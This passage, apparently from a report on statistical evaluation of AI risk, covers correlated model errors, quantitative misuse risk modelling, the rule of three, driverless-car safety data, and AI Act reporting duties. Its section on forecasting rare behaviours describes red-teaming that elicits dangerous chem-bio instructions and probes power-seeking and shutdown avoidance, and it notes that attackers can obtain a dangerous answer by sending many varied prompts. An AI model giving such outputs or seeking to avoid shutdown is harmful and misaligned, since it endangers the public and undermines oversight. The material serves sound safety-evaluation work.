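Nobody has measured the yearly correlation between serious faults at different firms, but there is good evidence that different models' errors on test questions are correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, whoever had made them.

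Similar results have appeared in narrower fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found more correlation between two highly capable models from different companies than between two weak models from the same company. In these simulations, therefore, using more providers did not remove the main cause of correlated failures. It is not known whether this holds in other fields.

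*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often models go wrong on the same items. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. Dividing nine by the design effect, 1 + 8 × 0.39, gives about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not bring the total above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent judges would be.

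The average correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how often all the models fail at once. Suppose there are four questions, and model A is wrong on questions 1 and 2 while model B is wrong on 1 and 3. If model C is wrong on 1 and 4, all three fail question 1. If C is wrong on 2 and 3 instead, they never all fail together. In both cases, the correlation between every pair's errors is zero.

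Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind among 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), whereas the correlations between pairs of models predicted a shared failure rate of only 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number, but the 95% interval for the observed rate, from 3.0% to 8.1%, excludes 2.3%.

Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, which make models that answered correctly look as if they shared an error. Kohli's answer key used the majority votes of 100 people, and two-thirds of the items came from the groups where those people disagreed moderately or strongly. The correlations are probably real, given how many tests show them, but their measured size depends on the quality of the marking.

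Researchers also disagree about how much harm shared judgement does. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if employers had picked applicants at random. But 20 employers with perfect judgement would all pick the same quarter and reject the other 75%, so universal rejection isn't in itself a sign of error. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using a single algorithm raises the risk of shutting people out everywhere. The case against a shared model is stronger when it makes outright mistakes, because every employer then wrongly rejects the same applicants.

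### From a benchmark score to the cost of cyberattacks

A law firm can count how often it uses an AI model and how often the model makes errors. Estimating how much damage criminals will do with a new model is much harder, because it depends on people the developer will never meet. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes a six-step method for these cases, adapted from industries such as nuclear power.

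Analysts first choose a set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. They then split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. Third, they use past incidents and expert review to estimate what each factor would be without AI. The table shows an invented scenario in which AI doubles the number of attempts and makes one step of the attack easier.

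| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts per group per year | 4 | 8 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 14% |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $4 million | $11.2 million |

An attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step. If an attack needs three steps with chances of 50%, 40% and 50%, it succeeds 10% of the time. Raising the first chance to 70% raises the overall chance to 14%.

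The fourth and fifth steps connect these factors to test results. Analysts pick a benchmark, rank its tasks by difficulty and ask experts what the chance of success, or the number of attempts, would be if a given task were the hardest a model could reliably solve. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss and revise their answers. One scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work.

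In the last step, a computer draws a value for every factor from one expert's ranges, calculates the expected damage, and repeats this many times across all the experts. This procedure, known as Monte Carlo simulation, produces a distribution of possible damage rather than a single figure. It serves the same purpose as combining the law firm's two uncertain estimates.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine types of cyberattack. The AI systems of 2025 increased the estimated damage in seven of them. No single factor explained the increase, and AI did not consistently help skilled attackers more than unskilled ones, or the reverse. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

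Nine human experts estimated the factors for only one of the nine scenarios. To cover more scenarios, the study used language models to simulate experts, and one person checked their estimates for implausible values. The models' estimates of the total risk were lower and less uncertain than the human experts' estimates, but the narrower ranges are not good evidence of greater knowledge. In the methodology paper, the simulated experts are five character profiles given to a language model, so there is little reason to treat their answers as five independent opinions.

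### Capability thresholds

Most leading developers use a simpler approach. Their safety policies set capability thresholds and commit the company to stronger safeguards if tests show that a model has crossed one. For example, a policy might require tighter security once a model can give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon.

A threshold of this kind uses a test score as a proxy for risk. In the invented cyberattack scenario, a benchmark could help estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, but it would not directly measure how many groups will attack or how much damage they will do. Two models with the same score could therefore pose very different risks if only vetted customers can use one and anybody can download the other. Two abilities that are each below their threshold may also be dangerous together.

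*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. None of the companies stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. xAI gave a figure for severity, more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but no probability. Most thresholds used undefined terms such as "meaningful uplift". None of the policies set a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

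SaferAI, which developed the six-step method, also carried out this assessment, and the criteria favour the kind of risk management it recommends. The assessment covers only what companies had written down in 2025, and their internal practice may be better or worse. But it is easy to check whether a policy contains a probability, so these particular findings depend little on the assessors' views.

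Capability thresholds are practical because developers can run a benchmark in days and repeat it for every new model, and an outsider can check the result. In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, but note that measuring it avoids the compounding uncertainty of likelihood estimates. They argue that such estimates for rare catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range instead of a clear threshold.

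### Whether to put numbers on uncertain risks

The case for quantifying risk starts from a premise that is hard to deny, which is that a company accepts some level of risk when it releases a model, whether or not it states that level. Setting a capability threshold also requires a judgement about how much harm a given score implies, and leaving that judgement unstated doesn't make it more accurate.

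Supporters also say that numbers let people compare the risks of AI with other dangers. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. A similar limit for AI would be useful, but the comparison would only be as reliable as the estimates used to make it. Engineers can test aircraft parts and study past accidents, while estimates of AI misuse still depend mostly on expert opinion.

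The stronger argument for splitting the risk into factors is that it shows where experts disagree. Two experts may both expect a "significant" increase in cyberattacks when one means a doubling and the other a fiftyfold rise. In the cyberattack study, experts' estimates varied much more for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than for the chances of success. If that pattern is general, better benchmarks alone won't resolve the disagreement, because they mainly help estimate the chances of success.

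Numerical forecasts, unlike vague ones, can also be shown to be wrong. Murray and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If yearly damage figures show no change, the analysts have to revisit their assumptions. This feedback will be slow because there are few records of damage attributable to AI, and cybercrime rises and falls for many other reasons.

Critics reply that these figures are guesses presented as measurements. How true this is depends on the risk. Ordinary ransomware attacks happen often enough that analysts have real data for estimating the risk without AI, but there is no comparable record for an AI-assisted pandemic.

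They can also object that multiplying uncertain factors gives ranges too wide to use. If an estimate is the product of five independent factors, each known to within a factor of three either way, the estimate is known only to within a factor of about 12 either way. That is too rough to rank two risks of similar size, but it is enough to distinguish risks that differ by a factor of 1,000, as the law firm's and the retailer's do. Quoting the range along with the estimate also avoids false precision.

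The charge of false precision is most convincing where the range is too narrow. A simulation reflects the experts' uncertainty about the factors in the model, but not the possibility that the model left something out. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risks with rare, extremely large losses. The method also ignores that more criminals will probably try an attack once it becomes easier, and it assumes that no attack succeeds by a route the analysts did not include. These simplifications all push the estimate down. They are systematic errors, like those from a faulty answer key, so consulting more experts would not correct them.

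For catastrophic misuse, it therefore seems reasonable to use numerical models to compare scenarios and find the most uncertain factors, while keeping cautious capability thresholds as the trigger for action. Raman and colleagues similarly recommend combining several kinds of criteria and leaving a margin of safety. They suggest comparing the upper end of an estimate's confidence interval with the limit, and collecting more data if the interval includes the limit.

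That rule is much easier to apply to an ordinary deployment, where the deployer can measure every factor. If the law firm is willing to accept €250 of harm a year, its central estimate of €100 is well within the limit, but its range of €35 to €290 extends above it. Before relying on the system, the firm could plant another 150 errors for the lawyer to find, or test the system on more contracts.

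## Rare and severe failures

The law firm can learn more by planting errors or checking contracts because its system makes mistakes often enough for the firm to count them. A test of ordinary size will probably not find a failure that happens once in 100,000 uses, so the tester has to work out how much to infer from a clean result.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, and a tester runs n independent trials. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would still happen 5% of the time:

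(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. (The Wilson limit is slightly higher, about 3.8/n, because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% at each end.) After 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure.

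The bound is the highest failure rate still plausible after the test, and the true rate may be far lower. But a system needs to be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, it will complete 300,000 trials without a failure only 5% of the time. At 1 in a million, it will do so 74% of the time. If the tester allows one failure, the bound rises to 4.7/n, so the test needs about 474,000 trials.

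### What testing alone cannot show

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that testing alone can't establish the reliability expected of the most critical software. Aviation, for example, sets a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this limit would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with a thousand copies running day and night.

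Their argument also has a Bayesian form. Suppose the tester starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After n clean tests,

chance that the next m uses are all clean = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the chance that the next 1,000 uses will also be free of failures is about 50%, and the chance that the next million will be is 0.1%. A failure-free record therefore supports confidence over a future period of about the same length, but not over one a thousand times as long.

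RAND, a US research organisation, applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in 2016. American drivers were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

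### What driverless cars have since shown

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same cities, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Its figures imply that its cars had three crashes involving a serious injury or a death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance.

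*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. It compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. In those years, companies had to report even trivial contacts to the US road safety regulator, while people often don't report real crashes, so the researchers read every report and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted 64 crashes that met this test for Waymo's driverless cars.

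| Record | Outcome | Difference from human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Any police-reportable crash | 68% fewer | 60% to 75% fewer |
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Crash with a non-fatal injury | 81% fewer | 68% to 89% fewer |
| Waymo, 271 million miles | Crash with any reported injury | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% fewer |
| Waymo, 271 million miles | Crash with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% fewer |

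The Waymo intervals here are approximate. They are calculated from the number of crashes and treat the human rates as exact, which makes little difference because those rates are based on billions of miles.

RAND's arithmetic was right, but far fewer than billions of miles were enough here because the difference is so large and injuries are much more common than deaths. Showing a 20% improvement would have taken many more miles. Waymo gathered these miles by running a taxi service, so the public was exposed to whatever risk there was before the strongest evidence was available.

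Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes at all in three cities, and the rule of three shows how much each of those zeros is worth.

| City | Million miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The Los Angeles record is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers there, and the Austin record only just counts as strong evidence of the same for that city. A fleet as dangerous as Atlanta's human drivers would have a clean record over the same distance about 15% of the time, so Atlanta's clean record is weak evidence by itself.

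Fatal crash rates remain harder to judge. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, but they would have expected only 1.1 at the human rate, and a fleet with that rate would have none a third of the time. Over 271 million miles, the same rate would give about six. Waymo had at most three, because its count of serious crashes includes fatal ones. Three fatal crashes would not yet be enough to show that Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate, because a fleet at the human rate would have three or fewer about 15% of the time.

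Some biases in these comparisons favour Waymo and others count against it. About half of its cars in the police-reportable crashes were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. When Waymo can't get a police report in time, it marks the severity of the crash as unknown, which could make its count of serious crashes too low. On the other hand, Waymo doesn't adjust the human figures for serious crashes that nobody reported, which could make human drivers look safer than they are. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't mean that the cars drive as well as a sober, attentive person.

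Insurance claims don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison covering 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers overall. They were still 90% lower than for people driving the newest cars with modern safety features, so better vehicles explain little of the difference.

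These findings cannot be assumed to apply to other companies. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that calculating a crash rate requires the operator's mileage, so studies can cover only operators that publish it. Companies with poor safety records have less reason to publish theirs.

### Evidence from before the test

A Bayesian analysis can combine new tests with earlier evidence. If the earlier evidence is worth m tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate after n new failure-free tests is roughly 3/(n + m). For example, if the previous version of a system passed 299,000 tests and they count in full for the new version, 1,000 more passes lower the bound to about 1 in 100,000.

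This assumes that the old version's record applies fully to the new one. If each old test is worth only a tenth of a new one, the bound is about 1 in 10,000. The 1,000 new tests can't show which weighting is right, because they would probably show no failures either way. A strong claim based on a short test therefore needs prior evidence that is almost as strong as the claim. Some engineering fields have such evidence, for example a mathematical proof that a small program is correct. A new language model has no comparable proof, and its makers can't yet rule out faults by inspecting it.

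### Testing where failures are likely

Testers can also concentrate on the cases most likely to go wrong. Pan and colleagues describe several ways to do this, including deliberately corrupted inputs, bad weather and faults in the tools that a system depends on. Such a test produces more failures than ordinary use would. To estimate the ordinary rate, the tester weights each failure by how common that case really is:

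weight = share of such cases in use / share of such cases in the test

Suppose 1% of questions to a medical chatbot concern children's doses. The chatbot fails on one in 1,000 of these and never on other questions, so its overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. A random test of 10,000 questions would probably find no failures. If half of the 10,000 questions concern children's doses, the tester can expect five failures. To correct for the oversampling, each failure is given a weight of 1%/50%, or 0.02, and 5 × 0.02 / 10,000 gives the correct rate of 1 in 100,000.

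The method depends on knowing which questions are likely to cause failures. In this example, the other 5,000 questions produced no failures, so the rule of three allows a failure rate of up to 0.06% on them, about 60 times the estimated overall rate. The tester can ignore this possibility only with a good reason to believe that the failures are confined to children's doses. The weights also have to be right. If questions about children's doses make up 3% of actual use instead of 1%, the true rate is three times the estimate.

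Simulation makes such tests easier to run, especially for driving. *TeraSim* (2025) ran the planning software of Autoware Universe, an open driving system, through about 6,000 simulated episodes and measured 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, over 2,000 times the rate it gives for human drivers. A crash rate this high can be detected in relatively few miles, but showing that software crashes as rarely as people do would take about 1.6 million crash-free simulated miles. Even then, the result would apply to real roads only as far as the simulated traffic behaves like real traffic. The test also gave the software perfect information about its surroundings, so it could not reveal crashes caused by failing to see something.

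### Forecasting from the worst cases in a small test

A test that records one answer per prompt usually cannot distinguish a prompt that a model refuses 9,999 times out of 10,000 from one that it always refuses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a study led by Anthropic, instead measured each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model gives the dangerous output being tested for when it answers that prompt once.

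Most prompts have tiny elicitation probabilities, and the risk lies mainly in the few with the highest. The study found that these top values often follow a regular pattern. If Q(n) is the probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, then

−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

where the tester estimates C and k from the ten highest values in the test. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. The exponent of ten has gone from −6 to −4, so it shrinks by a third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold.

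| Number of prompts | Approximate elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (from the test) | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 6.5% |

The forecast is sensitive to the few values it is based on. If the second figure were 1 in 32,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from 1.7% to 0.3%.

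To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of the prompts and compared them with what happened on much larger sets, mostly of 10,000 to 90,000. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test prompts instead of only the highest. The table converts their average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

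| Quantity | Forecast from the highest values | Forecast from the whole curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | Off by a factor of 50 | Off by a factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | Off by a factor of 6 to 7 | Off by a factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one dangerous output | Off by a factor of 20 | Off by a factor of 300 |

Most forecasts of the highest probability (72%) were within a factor of ten, so a minority of very bad forecasts raises the first average. The method underestimated that probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. For a safety test, it is better to err towards overestimating.

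Most of these results concern the chance that a model produces one exact dangerous sentence, which is easy to calculate from the model's internal probabilities. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled whole answers and looked for a key piece of information anywhere in them. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the most effective prompt would have more than a 50% chance of eliciting that information. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, with 100,000 different instructions describing the model's job. A model's answers to such questions may be a poor guide to how it acts.

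These forecasts assume that the pattern among the ten highest values continues far beyond the test, and that prompts in deployment come from the same source as those in the test. The study checked the first assumption for deployments up to about 1,000 times as large as the test. Popular models answer billions of prompts a day, so forecasting their failures means extrapolating much further. The method seems good enough to show developers that failures may occur in deployment even if a test of 1,000 prompts finds none, but not to certify that a failure rate will stay below one in a billion.

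### Losses in the worst cases

Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so it can be the same for a common nuisance and a rare disaster. Suppose two AI agents handle refunds for an online shop. Agent A overpays by €100 in 10% of cases. Agent B overpays in only one case in 10,000, but by €100,000. Both lose €10 per case on average.

Expected shortfall, which financial analysts also call conditional value at risk, distinguishes the two agents. It is the average loss in the worst share of cases, such as the worst 1%. Out of 10,000 cases, that is the 100 with the largest losses. Agent A loses €100 in each of them. Agent B loses €100,000 in one and nothing in the other 99, for an average of €1,000.

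| Cases included | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | €10 | €10 |
| Worst 10% | €100 | €100 |
| Worst 1% | €100 | €1,000 |
| Worst 0.1% | €100 | €10,000 |

The choice of share matters a lot, and it depends on how large a loss the shop could survive. A simple percentile, even the 99.9th, would miss the problem here because agent B loses nothing in 99.9% of cases.

The worst-share loss is hardest to estimate when failures are rare and severe, which is also when it is most useful. A test of 1,000 cases would contain none of agent B's disasters about 90% of the time. By the rule of three, that result would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, or an expected loss of €300 per case at €100,000 per failure. If the shop blocks any refund that overpays by more than €500 until a person approves it, the same test result limits the expected loss to €1.50 per case. A hard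 limit on severity can lower this bound more than a very large test can, and it doesn't require anyone to estimate a tiny probability.

Pan and colleagues think that AI agents commonly have losses like agent B's, with mostly harmless failures and a few catastrophic ones. The average severity of past failures is then a poor guide, since those failures may not include any of the catastrophes. Scores can also hide the difference between rare, severe failures and more frequent, milder ones. Rabanser and colleagues calculate an agent's safety score as one minus the probability of a violation times its average severity, with weights of 0.25 for low severity and 1 for high. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits low-severity violations in 4%. Rabanser and colleagues also report frequency and severity separately, which distinguishes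 the two agents. But a scale on which the worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest would not suit an agent that can delete a company's database.

### Dependence, attackers and change

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and many test sets contain fewer of these than their size suggests. If 1,000 tests without a failure come from 100 templates with ten versions each, and results within a template are as similar as they were on Qiu's arithmetic problems, the tests provide about as much information as 130 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.3% to 2.3%.

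Failures in use can cluster too. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions between 2017 and 2019 on which test cars in California left self-driving mode. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent, and Pony AI's varied about three times as much. Waymo's apparent improvement of about 2% a month would have been close to statistically significant if the events had been independent, but after correction for the extra variation it was well within what chance could produce. Fleets are especially likely to show this pattern because every car runs the same software, so a bad update affects them all.

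Attackers are a more serious problem, because they choose their inputs. If one prompt in 100,000 gets a dangerous answer, most users will never see one. But an attacker whose program sends 300,000 independently varied prompts has a 95% chance of getting at least one, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. An attacker who learns from each refusal will probably need fewer prompts, and can then share the one that worked. For misuse, the effort a skilled attacker needed is therefore more informative than how often random prompts get dangerous answers.

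Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt. They note that testers can search for dangerous prompts directly, but that they may find failures too rare to matter, or miss common ones by searching in the wrong place. Forecasts can help direct the search. When the researchers used forecasts to choose between many prompts from a cheap model and fewer from an expensive one, they picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was more often better. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

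A record also loses value when the system changes. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a model, its instructions or its tools, and retesting whatever the change could affect. Following this advice strictly would leave very little evidence for any system that its provider updates every few weeks. If Waymo counted only 10 million miles on its newest software, with no serious crashes, the upper bound on its serious crash rate would be 0.3 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.21. Its full record is relevant only to the extent that the newest version drives like the older ones, and it provides little evidence about driving in snow because it rarely snows in any of the cities covered.

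Monitoring can make up for some of this. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probabilities during actual use and updating the forecast as they rise. A provider could then learn of the risk before the first dangerous answer appears, but this method would work only for behaviours that someone had thought to measure.

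## What deployers should be told

A provider can retest its system and track its failures, but most deployers have to rely on the figures the provider gives them. Those figures often come without any measure of uncertainty. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of whether AI hiring tools treat groups of applicants fairly. Of 28 reported sets of results, 21 gave only single figures, with no confidence interval, standard deviation or other measure of how much they might vary. Four gave such a measure for every result, and three for some results.

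The sample is only 22 academic studies, all published between 2018 and 2022 and listed in one 2025 survey of algorithmic hiring, so it is weak evidence of what companies tell their customers today. The review also reports its own headline figure, 75%, without an interval. If the 28 sets of results were a random sample, the interval would run from about 57% to 87%. But larger counts of benchmark papers and of the FDA's summaries of AI devices found similar gaps.

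Wilson and colleagues also found that 20 of the 21 fairness measures in these studies describe how large a disparity is, not how likely one is to occur. This is a smaller problem than the missing intervals, because a tester can usually calculate both size and likelihood from the same data.

### What the reporting schemes ask for

Recent guidance on reporting AI tests nearly always calls for an interval or a standard error, but it is less clear about which errors the interval should cover. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets a standard for how the reports that developers publish with new models should present benchmarks of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. At minimum, a report must give a measure of uncertainty, such as a standard error or a confidence interval with its confidence level. For full credit, it must also state how many times the developer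 ran the benchmark and show the uncertainty in the text, a table or a clearly labelled graph.

The standard includes sample text for a hypothetical model that scored an average of 47.3% over ten runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. Another sample passage gives the same average with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. Dividing 8.2 by the square root of ten gives a standard error of 2.6 points, which produces almost exactly the same interval. The interval therefore seems to reflect only random variation between runs, so it describes what Keller and colleagues call benchmark accuracy, not generalized accuracy. A developer could copy this example and earn full credit while leaving out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. The standard also requires developers to report the number of questions, so a careful reader could at least notice that the test was small.

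McCaslin and colleagues say that their standard covers only the quality of the reporting, not of the test itself. A poor test can earn full credit if the developer describes it fully.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells outside testers to record their settings and to report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals. It does not cover how to interpret the results. A buyer could therefore receive a correct interval from a tester who followed the guide, with no explanation of what it means for the buyer's own work.

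The guide also suggests using 70–80% of a benchmark's questions to tune the prompts and settings, and keeping the other 20–30% for the final score. This prevents the bias that comes from choosing a prompt by its score, but it widens the interval, because a benchmark of 200 questions leaves only 40 to 60 for the final score. For a system that is right 80% of the time, the margin of error would be about 11 points with 50 questions, compared with 5.5 points with all 200. The guide calls the 70–80% split a rule of thumb, and adds that the number of questions matters more than the share. A deployer should therefore ask how many questions the final score is based on.

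NIST published its draft guide to automated benchmarks in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and advises testers not to claim more than the benchmark covers. Princeton University notes in its comment that the draft also warns that the statistical analysis may not account for the effects of prompt format or the test environment. Princeton asks NIST to also have testers state whether a claim applies to a system working alone or under human supervision, since 90% accuracy may be enough for a supervised system but not for one working alone.

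NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released in late November, asks for comments on a different draft.

### A detailed checklist and an optional field

*EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough treatment of uncertainty. The researchers reviewed 52 papers on testing practice and interviewed 12 people who run or use such tests. In their checklist, they ask testers to name the sources of uncertainty they considered, such as the choice of questions or the grader's mistakes, and the ones they left out. They also ask testers how they calculated the uncertainty, what they assumed in doing so and how they chose the sample size. The answers would show whether an interval covers only chance variation between repeated runs.

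The website that puts the scheme into practice is less demanding, because the data format it draws on makes uncertainty an optional field. The site gathers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and warns readers when two organisations report scores more than 5 points apart for the same model and benchmark, but this warning does not account for chance. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of success on a fifth of the questions and always gives the same result on the rest. If two organisations each run it once on the same 50 questions, their scores will differ by more than 5 points about a quarter of the time. With 200 questions, that happens about 2% of the time. On a benchmark with 10,000 questions, a gap of 3 points would almost certainly have a cause other than chance, but the site would not flag it.

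Readers usually have little information for judging the results on the site. In 96.5% of cases, the report of a result omits at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Only 1.8% of model-benchmark pairs have results from more than one party. In 52% of the 181 groups that allow a comparison between organisations, the results differ by more than 5 points.

Reuel and colleagues also report that the median benchmark has only 10.7% of the documentation their scheme calls for. This figure probably understates how much documentation exists, because their database had a matching description for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Some of the missing information may be in papers that the software had not processed.

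### What the EU's AI Act requires

All of these schemes are voluntary. The EU's AI Act will be binding for the systems it classes as high-risk, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use.

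Article 13 also requires those instructions to give the accuracy that the provider has tested and that the deployer can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. They must describe circumstances that could lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, the provider must add the system's performance for particular groups of people and relevant information about the test data.

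Neither article mentions confidence intervals or the number of test cases. The brochure's "92% accurate" gives a metric and a level, so it arguably meets the wording of Article 15, but it would not meet Article 13 because it doesn't mention anything that could change the figure. The duty to state the accuracy a deployer "can expect" is a good argument for giving a range instead of a single figure.

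The Act does not define "appropriate" accuracy, and people can reasonably disagree about which comparison it calls for. It requires providers to take account of the state of the art, so a referral system that catches 91% of urgent letters might be acceptable if rival products catch 85%. But if nurses catch 97% without it, a hospital could object that 91% is too low. What counts as appropriate could also depend on whether the remaining risk is acceptable for the intended use, which depends partly on how soon somebody reads the unflagged letters.

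The comparison with acceptable risk seems to fit the Act best, because the Act separately requires providers to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It is also the hardest to check because, as Gasiola and colleagues found, there is no official method for calculating that risk. A provider can therefore defend quite different levels of accuracy as appropriate, and deployers should ask which comparison it made.

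These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk areas, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. If the referral system counts as a medical device, which seems likely, the hospital can't rely on Articles 13 and 15 until the later date. Until then, it has to ask for the same information in its purchase contract.

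Slow progress on technical standards was one reason for the delay. A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been preparing a harmonised standard on accuracy and robustness. The international draft standard ISO/IEC DIS 4213 covers how to measure the performance of systems that classify, predict quantities, group data or make recommendations. National standards bodies vote and comment on a draft international standard (DIS), so the text may still change. Following an ISO standard doesn't in itself create a presumption of compliance with the Act.

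A measurement standard should make it easier to compare two providers' figures. It can't settle how many missed letters a hospital should accept.

### One claim rewritten

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes that any report of an AI test cover at least the purpose of the measurement and the uses it applies to, the method, the system and its settings, and the limits on interpretation, including statistical uncertainty. The brochure for the referral system gave only "92% accurate on 400 test cases". A fuller statement, with invented details, could read as follows.

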